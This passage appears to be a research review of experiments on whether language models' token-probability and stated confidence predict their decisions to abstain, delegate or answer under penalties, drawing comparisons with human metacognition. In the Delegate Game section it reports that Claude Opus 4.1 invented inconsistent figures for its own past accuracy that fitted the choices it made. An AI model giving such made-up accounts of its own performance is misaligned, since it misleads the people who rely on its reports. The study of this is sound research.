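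## Experiments on whether confidence predicts deferral

Kumaran and colleagues asked each model the same 1,000 obscure factual questions, taken from SimpleQA, several times under different rules. Another language model wrote three wrong options for each question. In Phase 1, the model had to pick one of the four options, and the experimenters recorded its confidence in that pick from its token probabilities. In Phase 2, it could also abstain. Phase 3 was an intervention on one model's activations. Phase 4 kept the option to abstain, and the prompt also stated how confident the model should be before answering. Because the confidence measure comes from Phase 1, where the model could not abstain, the decision to abstain cannot have influenced it.

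### Abstaining below a threshold

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in Phase 1. In Phase 2 it abstained on 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. To see whether Phase 1 confidence predicted the abstentions, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)$$

Here $C$ is confidence, $D$ is how often GPT-4o gets the question right over repeated runs, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Near the middle of the fitted curve, an extra 10 percentage points of confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely. GPT-4o had an even chance of abstaining at a confidence of about 77%, but this figure is uncertain because the published coefficients for the version of the equation with confidence alone give 56%.

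Confidence might predict abstention only because both depend on some feature of the question. Kumaran and colleagues therefore controlled for difficulty, retrieval and wording. They measured difficulty by running GPT-4o 20 times on every question with the options shuffled. They measured retrieval by searching Wikipedia and scoring how closely the best article matched the question. To control for wording, they converted each question into a list of numbers that represents its topic and phrasing, and kept the ten most informative dimensions. In a regression that included confidence and all three controls, the standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times as large as any other.

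The difficulty control is the most convincing, because GPT-4o's confidence on one occasion predicted abstention even after accounting for its usual success on that question. The other two controls are coarse. The Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions, all of which scored zero, and the ten dimensions capture only 23% of the variation among questions. GPT-4o could still have been reacting to a finer cue, such as a particular kind of name.

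It also chose which questions to skip much less well than its confidence would have allowed. Accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on the 434 it answered. If its AUROC on the full set was the reported 0.90, answering the 434 questions on which it was most confident would have made at least 81% of its answers right. That AUROC may be too generous, since Kumaran and colleagues report both 0.81 and 0.62 for the token-probability confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B. But the relationship was also loose in the regression, where confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, on a scale from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction).

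The Phase 2 prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, and advised the model to choose "5" if it saw no clearly correct answer. An abstention could therefore mean "none of these is right" rather than "I am not sure which is right".

Phase 4 dropped that warning. The prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently from 0 to 100, answer if the rating was above a threshold $T$, and otherwise output "5" to seek the advice of an all-knowing model. No advice followed, so in practice this was abstention. Kumaran and colleagues varied $T$ from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its Phase 1 confidence and the threshold had almost equal influence, with standardised effects of 1.09 and 1.03. Leaving out a small term for difficulty, the threshold at which it was evenly split between answering and abstaining was

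$$T_{50} = -97.6 + 1.80\,C$$

At 80% confidence this gives −97.6 + 144 = 46.4. A model that followed the instruction exactly would be evenly split at a threshold of 80%. GPT-4o was evenly split when the prompt set a threshold of only about 46%. The same fit also gives the chance of abstaining at any other threshold, as $\sigma((T - T_{50})/31)$:

| Confidence | Threshold at which GPT-4o is evenly split | Chance of abstaining when the threshold equals its confidence |
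|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 83% |
| 70% | 28% | 79% |
| 80% | 46% | 75% |
| 90% | 64% | 70% |

With exact compliance, every row of the last column would be 50%. Abstention also falls only gradually as confidence rises. At 80% confidence and a threshold of 10%, the fitted model still gives a 24% abstention rate. Even at a threshold of zero, GPT-4o was more likely to abstain than to answer when its confidence was below about 54%.

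Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o weights errors more heavily than unnecessary abstentions. This would be sensible because the prompt offers expert advice and mentions no penalty for using it. Part of the mismatch may also come from the measurement, because the $C$ in the formula is a rescaled token probability, and the researchers did not see the silent rating that GPT-4o was supposed to compare with the threshold.

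Confidence predicted abstention in all four models analysed, but its weight relative to the threshold varied. A change of one percentage point in confidence offset a threshold change of 1.80 points in GPT-4o, 1.49 in Qwen 80B, 1.05 in DeepSeek 671B and 0.66 in Gemma.

The selection of models and prompts limits how far these results generalise. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of questions in Phase 2. With GPT-4o's Phase 4 prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect overall. The experimenters then had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. This choice made it almost certain that the threshold would matter, but not that Gemma would abstain on its low-confidence questions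 first, so the finding about confidence is still informative.

### Delegating to a teammate

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate. The model has to infer the threshold for passing from the teammate's record. The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions, the model's own answers to them, and marks showing which ones the teammate got right.

Ackerman tested 17 models on SimpleQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The models first answered every question in a baseline test. The main measure was the partial correlation between getting a question right in that test and choosing to answer it in the game. This is the correlation that remains after removing the effects of other variables, which included the question's subject, its length, the share of characters that are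 not letters and, for GPQA, human ratings of difficulty. Ackerman also asked the models that return token probabilities what percentage of college-educated people would get each question right, and controlled for their answers, because confidence and deferral could both just respond to questions that are hard for everybody.

The remaining correlations were positive for many models but never higher than 0.3, and few models had significant correlations on all four question sets. Correctness is a poor stand-in for confidence, however. The AUROC of the models' token probabilities was between 0.5 and 0.75, so a model could follow its confidence perfectly and still delegate many questions it would have got right. Ackerman therefore repeated the analysis with the entropy of the answer probabilities in the baseline test:

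$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. The correlation between low entropy and the decision to answer reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

One reason it was not higher is that some models leaned strongly towards either answering or delegating. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even to one with a perfect record. OpenAI's four models leaned significantly towards answering in 15 of 16 comparisons, while xAI's Grok 3 leaned towards delegating. A model with such a bias can have a useful confidence signal and still make decisions that barely vary with it.

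Models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions the models were good at. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices without being asked. It invented different figures for its past accuracy in different explanations (22%, 36% and 64%), and these tended to fit the choice it then made.

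Good delegation should let a team do better than either member alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, outscoring its better member by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member alone. The correlations show that models use some information about their own confidence, but their team scores benefit little from it.

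### Penalties that barely change behaviour

In RiskEval, the prompt gives the penalty for a wrong answer, λ. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used it to score ten models by the quiz rules described earlier. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100, which moves the best threshold from 9% to 99%. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set written by experts; the hardest part of GPQA; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

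The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence barely changed either, as it should, because a penalty does not affect whether an answer is right. Wang, Zhou and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if it had applied the optimal rule to its own stated confidence. The table gives some of their results for penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided the scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties.

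| Model and question set | ECE | Decisions consistent with stated confidence | Score from the model's decisions | Score from the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.479 | 19.2% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.499 | 40.3% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-nano, GPQA | 0.089 | 0.5% | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, GPQA | 0.070 | 16.0% | −0.107 | +0.002 |
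| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA | 0.066 | 42.0% | −0.063 | +0.007 |

The optimal rule improved GPT-5-nano's score on Humanity's Last Exam mainly by making it abstain on nearly every question, which requires no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model's average stated confidence was 51%, far below the thresholds of 91% to 99% that the penalties for wrong answers imply. Its improvement therefore doesn't show that it had a good confidence signal it was failing to use. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, while all ten models tested on that exam had negative scores even under the optimal rule.

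The ten models were badly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, with ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85. Their results there show that models do not act on the confidence they state, whether or not it is accurate. GPQA is a better example of good calibration alongside bad deferral. When a wrong answer lost at least ten points, GPT-5-nano's ECE was 0.089, but its decisions agreed with its stated confidence on only 0.5% of the questions. It answered anyway, even though its stated confidence averaged about 68%.

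Acting on stated confidence can lower a model's score. GPT-5-nano answered nearly every GSM8K question correctly, but its average stated confidence was 81%. Across all penalties, applying the optimal rule to its stated confidence would have lowered its score from 0.434 to 0.425, because it would have abstained on questions it could answer.

The prompt's wording may have contributed to the low rate of abstention. After explaining the scoring, the prompt told the model to provide its best answer and state its confidence, which reads like a request for an answer. But abstention hardly changed when Wang, Zhou and colleagues added an instruction to abstain if this confidence was too low.

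### A threshold or a penalty

These results are compatible if models follow a threshold stated in the prompt but do not derive one from a penalty. Kumaran and colleagues gave the threshold as a percentage, while in RiskEval the model had to calculate it from the penalty λ, as λ/(1+λ), and compare it with its confidence. If this explanation is right, the RiskEval models would be failing to decide correctly when to defer, but their confidence signal could still be sound.

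A direct test would give one model the same questions twice, once telling it to answer only if it is more than 90% confident and once setting a penalty of nine points for a wrong answer. None of the experiments described here does this. In the closest one, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models explicit scoring rules on multiple-choice questions. One of the models was GPT-4o, so its behaviour under a penalty can be compared with its behaviour in Phase 4.

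With a penalty of eight points, the best confidence threshold for answering is 89%. On GPQA, GPT-4o averaged −3.34 points per question when the prompt mentioned neither the scoring nor an option to refuse, and −3.21 when it mentioned both, so it can have gained very little from refusing. By contrast, under an instructed threshold of 90%, Kumaran and colleagues' fitted rule predicts that GPT-4o will abstain 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The reconciliation predicts this pattern, although the two experiments used different questions and wording.

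Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the stakes. They used a scoring rule under which a right answer earned nothing, a wrong answer lost one point and refusing scored zero, so answering could never score better than refusing. On GPQA questions, the models refused 6% to 42% of the time. When the questions were replaced with a pure gamble with the same stakes, such as a choice among four boxes, the same models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could work out the right policy from the payoffs, but they mostly failed to apply it when given a question.

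Wu and colleagues found that it helped to use separate prompts to get an answer, get a confidence in that answer, and decide whether to submit it under the scoring rule. The table shows average points per question with a penalty of eight. Refusing every question would score zero.

| Model and question set | One prompt with the scoring rule | Three separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, medical exam questions | 0.16 | 0.48 |
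| GPT-4o, general knowledge (MMLU) | −0.08 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o, GPQA | −3.21 | −0.05 |
| o3-mini, GPQA | −1.74 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | −1.41 | −0.23 |

The GPQA scores have the same weakness as the RiskEval scores, since refusing every question would have scored higher. The first two rows are stronger evidence because GPT-4o scored well above zero, so it must have kept many right answers while refusing many wrong ones. Its confidence was useful once a separate step applied it. Listing the same steps within a single prompt did not consistently help. The results for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 suggest that training a model to reason at length did not remove the problem.

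This evidence supports a failure of policy, but separate prompts also tended to improve accuracy and calibration, so some of the gain may have come from better answers and better-calibrated confidence. Calibration also mattered. When Wu and colleagues compared two ways of asking for confidence, the better-calibrated one led to higher final scores in 10 of 12 comparisons.

The reconciliation is also too simple, because models can ignore a stated threshold and can adjust to one they have to infer. Gemma ignored an explicit threshold until the experimenters found wording that worked, and models in the Delegate Game delegated more to better teammates without being given a threshold. Ackerman also ran a version with no teammate, in which a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost one and passing scored zero. The results were broadly similar, although the models' choices depended more on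 their estimates of how hard the question would be for other people. When no threshold is stated, models respond only weakly to incentives, and their response depends on how the experimenter presents the choice.

Differences in which models were included and how much they reasoned could also account for part of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues dropped the one model that hardly abstained, whereas Wang, Zhou and colleagues kept such models and made their behaviour the main finding. The models in Phases 2 and 4 had to reply with a single digit, while Wu and colleagues' models explained their reasoning before they answered or refused. Evidence from newer models suggests that reasoning first makes a model more likely to answer.

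### Results from newer models

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Half of its 15,000 questions have an answer, and the other half call for a refusal, usually because information is missing or a premise is false. When Lei and colleagues switched on reasoning in four models, all four got more of the answerable questions right but refused fewer of those that called for a refusal. In Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 60% to 74%, while correct refusals fell from 82% to 58%.

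Each question also had a penalty for a wrong answer, from a few points to many, based on language models' comparisons of how serious an error would be. The main score, UtilityAUC, runs from 0 for the worst possible system to 1 for the best. It rewards right answers and justified refusals, and deducts the assigned penalty for an error. Four models answered the questions with no extra instruction, with a plain hint that they could refuse, and with an instruction to consider each question's risks first.

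| Model | No extra instruction | Hint about refusing | Instruction to consider risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

The plain hint helped all four models substantially. Asking them to think about risk helped two of them about as much and the other two hardly at all. This resembles RiskEval's finding that models handle stakes poorly, but this task was harder in one respect: the models weren't told the consequences and had to estimate them. A model could therefore fail because it estimated them badly, rather than because it didn't act on a good estimate.

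Lei and colleagues scored five models using only their choices to answer or refuse, and then again with their responses ranked by stated confidence. The ranking improved UtilityAUC for every model, by 0.056 to 0.065 without the refusal hint and by 0.029 to 0.043 with it, so stated confidence contained useful information that the models' choices did not. The smaller gain with the hint suggests that the hint led the models to use some of that information when choosing.

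*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) reports a gap between stated probabilities and decisions in 12 frontier models. The models faced questions chosen to be unpredictable, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. They could give a probability, search the web or decline because nobody could know. Given only the question, they gave a probability 6.5% of the time. This rose to 54.0% when the prompt added a professional-looking panel of market indicators, but the probabilities they stated barely changed. Invented indicators had about the same effect as real ones.

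Aggarwal concludes that the failure lies in the model's decision to act, not in its belief. However, the experiment counts any probability as a commitment, even 52%, which is close to admitting ignorance. Only 7.5% of responses to the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points from 50%. The models also differed widely, which is lost in the average. Four never committed, and three committed with or without a panel.

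When Aggarwal asked the models to classify each question as knowable or unknowable before acting, they called 90% of the questions unknowable and gave a probability on only 0.4% of those. This fits well with what Wu and colleagues found. As with the three separate prompts, the models mostly acted on a judgement once they had stated it.

None of these studies tests a model with excellent calibration under explicit penalties. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.027 on chemistry questions, where its accuracy and average stated confidence were both about 84%. If a model like that still answered everything at a penalty of 100, poor calibration could not be the reason. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the usual benchmarks reward guessing because they count only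 right answers. They propose making the penalty for errors explicit in the test and checking whether models adjust their abstentions to it. Running such tests on well-calibrated models would provide the missing evidence.

### What a correlation leaves open

Response competition, which complicates the animal experiments, could also occur here. In Phases 2 and 4, the probabilities of the digit for abstaining and the digits for the four options must add up to one, so the model can abstain simply because none of the options has a high probability.

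Ackerman tried to remove the competition between answers and the option to defer with a version of the game in which the model first output only its decision to answer or delegate. If it chose to answer, it was shown the question again. The correlation with entropy became weaker but generally remained, so this competition may explain some of the effect but cannot explain all of it.

A common cause of confidence and abstention is harder to rule out. Familiar names in a question could raise the model's confidence and separately make it less likely to abstain. Controlling for difficulty and topic removes only the part of this effect that those variables capture. The correlation would still support the claim that confidence and deferral use the same information, but changing the model's confidence might not change when it abstains.

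Phase 4 has a related limit. Kumaran and colleagues argue that an instructed threshold changes the decision rule and leaves confidence essentially unchanged, because Phase 1 confidence predicts abstention at every threshold. But they recorded that confidence in a separate run, before the model had seen any threshold, so it could not have shown a change. When they used the probabilities from Phase 4 instead, the correlation with abstention was −0.91 for confidence and 0.11 for the threshold, compared with −0.69 and 0.63 when they used Phase 1 confidence. The Phase 4 probabilities already reflected the instruction, so the experiment cannot show whether an underlying sense of confidence stayed the same.

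The absence of a correlation is also ambiguous. When a model answers every question, as with Llama 3.1 in Phase 2 and most models in RiskEval, there is no variation for confidence to predict. The model may lack a usable confidence signal, or it may have a good one but a strong tendency to answer anyway. Wu and colleagues' results suggest the second explanation for GPT-4o, which refused selectively when a separate prompt was used for the decision to answer. Testing whether confidence causes abstention requires changing the confidence signal while keeping the question fixed, as Kumaran and colleagues attempted in Phase 3.

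## Whether deferral follows stated confidence or token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues used token probabilities to measure the confidence that they linked to abstention in Phases 2 and 4. They also collected the models' stated confidence in their Phase 1 answers. The two measures agreed only loosely, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.43 across the four models. Stated confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities.

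Stated confidence added a good deal to predictions of Phase 2 abstentions that already used token probabilities. It should have added little if abstention depended only on the model's best information about its answers. The table shows how well different sets of predictors explained these abstentions, measured by pseudo-R². Every column includes the controls for difficulty, retrieval and wording.

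| Model | Controls only | With token probabilities | With stated confidence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |

Stated confidence and token probabilities together predicted deferral better than one alone in all four models, so the two measures do not carry the same information. Poor calibration of stated confidence does not explain the improvement. Kumaran and colleagues recalibrated stated confidence using isotonic regression fitted on separate questions, which cut its expected calibration error from between 0.16 and 0.27 to at most 0.032. The recalibrated figures still improved the prediction in every model, although the improvement in Gemma fell from 0.064 to 0.019.

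With an explicit threshold in Phase 4, the stronger predictor of deferral varied by model. For GPT-4o, token probabilities added 0.072 to the prediction and stated confidence added 0.034. For Gemma, token probabilities added 0.005 and stated confidence added 0.035. For DeepSeek, stated confidence added only 0.002.

### The decision–truth gap

A measure that predicts errors less well but still helps to predict abstention must contain something besides information about errors. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) investigates what that is. Its experiment follows a design from animal research, in which a rodent judges which odour dominates a mixture and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again.

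A language model first answers a question. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and rates its confidence, either in words on a ten-class scale or as a number from 0 to 100. In a third call, it sees the question and its answer again and either commits, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which would replace the answer with "I don't know". The request for confidence doesn't mention this later choice.

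The decision–truth gap compares two AUROCs for the same confidence signal:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The abstention AUROC is the chance that a random answer the model commits to has higher confidence than a random answer it withholds. The correctness AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each, GPT-4o's stated confidence had an abstention AUROC of 0.76 and a correctness AUROC of 0.62, a gap of +0.14. For its token probabilities, the figures were 0.74 and 0.73, a gap close to zero.

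Kumaran calculated the gap for stated confidence in 46 combinations of model, question set, abstention prompt and rating format. It averaged +0.16. For token probabilities, which were available in 23 combinations, the average was not reliably different from zero. Many of the 46 combinations reuse the same answers with a different prompt or rating format, so they are far from 46 independent confirmations. But the gap for ratings in words was positive for all four models without reasoning on both question sets they answered:

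| Model and question set | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: abstention | Token probabilities: correctness | Token probabilities: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
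| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Stated confidence and token probabilities predict abstention about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.73 across the table's rows. The gaps differ because stated confidence is much worse at predicting correctness, with an average of 0.59 against 0.71. The table therefore doesn't support the conclusion that abstention follows stated confidence instead of token probabilities.

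These figures come from a prompt that included the false warning from Phase 2 that some questions had no correct option. With a neutral prompt, stated confidence predicted abstention somewhat better than token probabilities did (0.77 against 0.71), mostly because of Gemma 4. The rating format also matters, since Qwen's stated confidence had an abstention AUROC of 0.88 on SimpleQA when given as a number and 0.65 when given in words.

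### Two explanations of the gap

Kumaran considers two accounts of what stated confidence is. On the noisy-estimate account, it is the model's evidence $E$ that its answer is right, plus some noise:

$$S = E + \varepsilon$$

On the readiness account, it also contains a readiness to commit, $R$, that has nothing to do with whether the answer is right:

$$S = E + R$$

On both accounts, the model abstains when $S$ falls below a threshold.

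We can't use the gap to tell these accounts apart, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have one. Suppose such a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence, of which nine are right, and ten with 60% confidence, of which six are right. It abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because one 90% answer is wrong and six 60% answers are right. The gap between the two is +0.30, almost twice the average that Kumaran found, even though this model has neither a readiness to commit nor any noise.

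If a model abstains by comparing a signal with a threshold, that signal should therefore predict abstention better than it predicts correctness, producing a positive gap. The gap for token probabilities is near zero, which suggests that models do not simply apply a threshold to them, although a very loosely applied threshold could also produce a near-zero gap.

Kumaran tried to separate the accounts by removing from stated confidence whatever it shares with token probabilities, which stand in for the evidence $E$. For each model and question set, a straight line predicts stated confidence from token-probability confidence, and the remainder is the stated confidence minus that prediction. If the line predicts 80% for an answer and the stated confidence is 90%, the remainder is +10 points.

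Kumaran argues that if the noisy-estimate account is right, the part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain is pure noise and should predict neither abstention nor correctness. If the readiness account is right, it should predict abstention but not correctness. For ratings in words, its median AUROC was 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness, which matches the readiness account. By contrast, the part of token probabilities that stated confidence doesn't explain predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

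The problem with this argument is that, in the noisy-estimate account as Kumaran sets it out, the model applies its threshold to $S$, which already includes the noise, so the noise affects the decision too. For example, the evidence for two answers might warrant 70% confidence each, while noise raises the stated confidence to 80% for one and lowers it to 60% for the other. If the threshold is 70%, the model commits to the first answer and withholds the second. The remainders, +10 and −10, predict these decisions perfectly but carry no information about which answer is right. The noisy-estimate account thus predicts the same result as the readiness account, and their equations differ only in whether the extra term is called noise or readiness.

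The test rules out noise that affects only the reported confidence while the decision uses the evidence directly, because the part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain could not then predict abstention. The confidence rating and the decision came from separate calls, and the models without reasoning ran with no random sampling, so something about each answer must have affected both calls in the same way, beyond what the token probabilities capture. It might be a readiness to commit. It might equally be confidence in the ordinary sense that makes the same mistake each time about the answer's chance of being right, for example because a familiar name makes an answer look more plausible whenever the model reads it.

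An experimenter would have to change the reasons for committing while keeping the evidence the same to distinguish a mistaken estimate from a readiness to commit. RiskEval comes close because it varied the penalty for a wrong answer, but the models' stated confidence and decisions didn't change much, so its results fit either explanation.

Kumaran puts weight on the cases in which the remainder's correctness AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning that answers with a lower remainder were more often right. Leftover evidence could not produce that result, but the subtraction itself can when a model uses only a few confidence values. Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of the MMLU-Pro questions it rated numerically. Subtracting a line that rises with token probability from these nearly constant ratings left a remainder that was little more than the token probability in reverse order. Its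 correctness AUROC was 0.215, close to one minus the token probabilities' 0.80. Kumaran treats the ratings in this extreme case as unusable, but ratings in words have the same problem to a lesser degree because there are only ten possible ratings.

This problem also lowers the remainder's AUROC for abstention, so it can't explain why the remainder still predicts abstention. It does make the drop to 0.49 for correctness weaker evidence. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, removing the part shared with token probabilities cut the abstention AUROC of its ratings in words from 0.71 to 0.54, barely above chance, but for Gemma 4 the AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.77.

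### Reasoning models

A model that reasons at length has usually settled on an answer before writing it. The probability of the answer's token is then close to 1, even if doubts came up during the reasoning. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran therefore cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length, asked for the model's current answer and recorded the probabilities of the options. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, models often had not settled on an answer by that point, so Kumaran measured the probabilities after the reasoning had finished.

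This gives a poor yardstick. The table shows the correctness AUROC of each measure in the seven cases where both were available.

| Model and question set | Stated confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MMLU-Pro | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SuperGPQA | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.54 | 0.56 |
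| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SuperGPQA | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven. The decision–truth gap for stated confidence was about as large as in models without reasoning. It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale.

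Stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention after controlling for correctness and token probabilities. This is weak evidence that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit, because token probabilities may capture little of the model's evidence about its answer. Controlling for them would then leave most of that evidence in stated confidence. For Qwen on SuperGPQA, stated confidence kept 98% of its predictive power, but token probabilities predicted correctness barely better than chance.

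Gemini 3 Flash also shows that good calibration does not guarantee good deferral. On MMLU-Pro, it got 94% of the questions right and its stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.011, yet it committed to about three-quarters of its wrong answers instead of deferring. Its confidence was accurate on average but separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with a correctness AUROC of 0.68.

### First-order and second-order confidence

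Research on human decisions suggests how one system could have two measures of confidence that agree so little. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider a person judging whether a pattern is moving left or right. The person's internal evidence, $X_{act}$, is a number that is positive when the pattern seems to move right, and they answer "right" if it is positive and "left" if it is negative.

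On a first-order account, the same evidence determines both a choice and the confidence in it, with stronger evidence giving higher confidence. Confidence in a choice between two options can therefore never fall below 50%, because evidence that favoured the other option would have changed the choice. But people's confidence does sometimes fall below 50%, as when they press the wrong key and immediately know they have made a mistake.

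A second-order account explains this by giving confidence its own evidence, $X_{conf}$, which is related to $X_{act}$ but not identical to it. Confidence is then

$$z = P(a = d \mid X_{conf}, a, \Sigma)$$

where $a$ is the person's response, $d$ is the true direction, and $\Sigma$ describes how noisy the two kinds of evidence are and how closely they are correlated. The calculation is the same as for judging a colleague's answer. You have seen the same display, though not exactly as your colleague saw it. You know what they chose, and from both facts you estimate whether they were right. If the two kinds of evidence are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, this reduces to the first-order account.

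Fleming and Daw also describe a postdecisional account, in which confidence is based on all the evidence behind the choice plus any that arrives afterwards. This can explain why people notice their mistakes, but it rules out cases where confidence is based on less information than the choice. The second-order account allows such cases, including blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can discriminate objects well above chance but cannot tell when they have done so correctly.

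Kumaran, both alone and with colleagues, compares token probabilities to a first-order signal and stated confidence to a second-order one. The comparison is natural because a model's preferred answer among four options always has a token probability of at least 25%, but a model that reads its answer back can still rate its chances as "No chance". Also, in the models without reasoning, stated confidence predicts correctness less well than token probabilities do, so it must have lost some of the evidence behind the answer, which is inconsistent with the postdecisional account. Kumaran and colleagues say their results are consistent with a second-order account but do not establish one.

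The framework gives less support to the idea of a readiness to commit. In the equation above, $z$ is still a probability that the response is right. If $X_{conf}$ is noisier than $X_{act}$, second-order confidence will correlate weakly with the evidence behind the choice and be less useful for detecting errors, but it will still be only an estimate of correctness. A decision that relied partly on $X_{conf}$ would then follow stated confidence independently of token probabilities, as abstention does in these experiments.

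The second-order account distinctively predicts that people learn something from their own response. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments that support this. In both, people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones more efficiently when they had information about their own response. In one, confidence was also lower overall when people gave it after responding, as Fleming and Daw's model predicts. The equivalent test for a language model would compare its confidence when its answer is visible with its confidence when the answer is hidden. Neither Kumaran and colleagues nor Kumaran made that comparison, so the resemblance between stated confidence and second-order confidence in people remains an analogy.

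### Incomplete evidence and shared formats

How to interpret the remainder depends on how well token probabilities capture the model's evidence, and they may not capture all of it. Kim and Kang showed that token confidence in a fixed answer changes a lot when only the preceding text changes. The scale of the probabilities also matters. For GPT-4o, token probabilities and the controls explained Phase 2 abstention with a pseudo-R² of 0.153 after temperature scaling but only 0.063 before it, although the underlying scores were the same. A linear fit may therefore leave in the remainder some information that stated confidence shares with token probabilities nonlinearly.

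If the remainder were mainly leftover evidence, it should predict correctness as well as abstention, but it mostly did not predict correctness. Kumaran also found that stated confidence added little to a prediction of correctness that already used token probabilities. Its two formats each contributed a median of about 2% of what the full set of predictors explained. For Gemma 3 and Qwen on MMLU-Pro, however, ratings in words contributed 13% and 11%, and the remainder predicted correctness slightly better than chance. Leftover evidence probably accounts for part of the remainder in those two cases and a small part in the others.

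Another worry is that stated confidence might follow the decision closely because the two tasks look alike. In Kumaran's experiment, the model saw almost the same text when rating its confidence as when deciding whether to commit: the question, the options and the line stating its previous answer. Both times it had to judge an answer it had been shown, so any quirk in how a model reads its own answers would affect both. Token probabilities, by contrast, came from a prompt that did not yet contain an answer.

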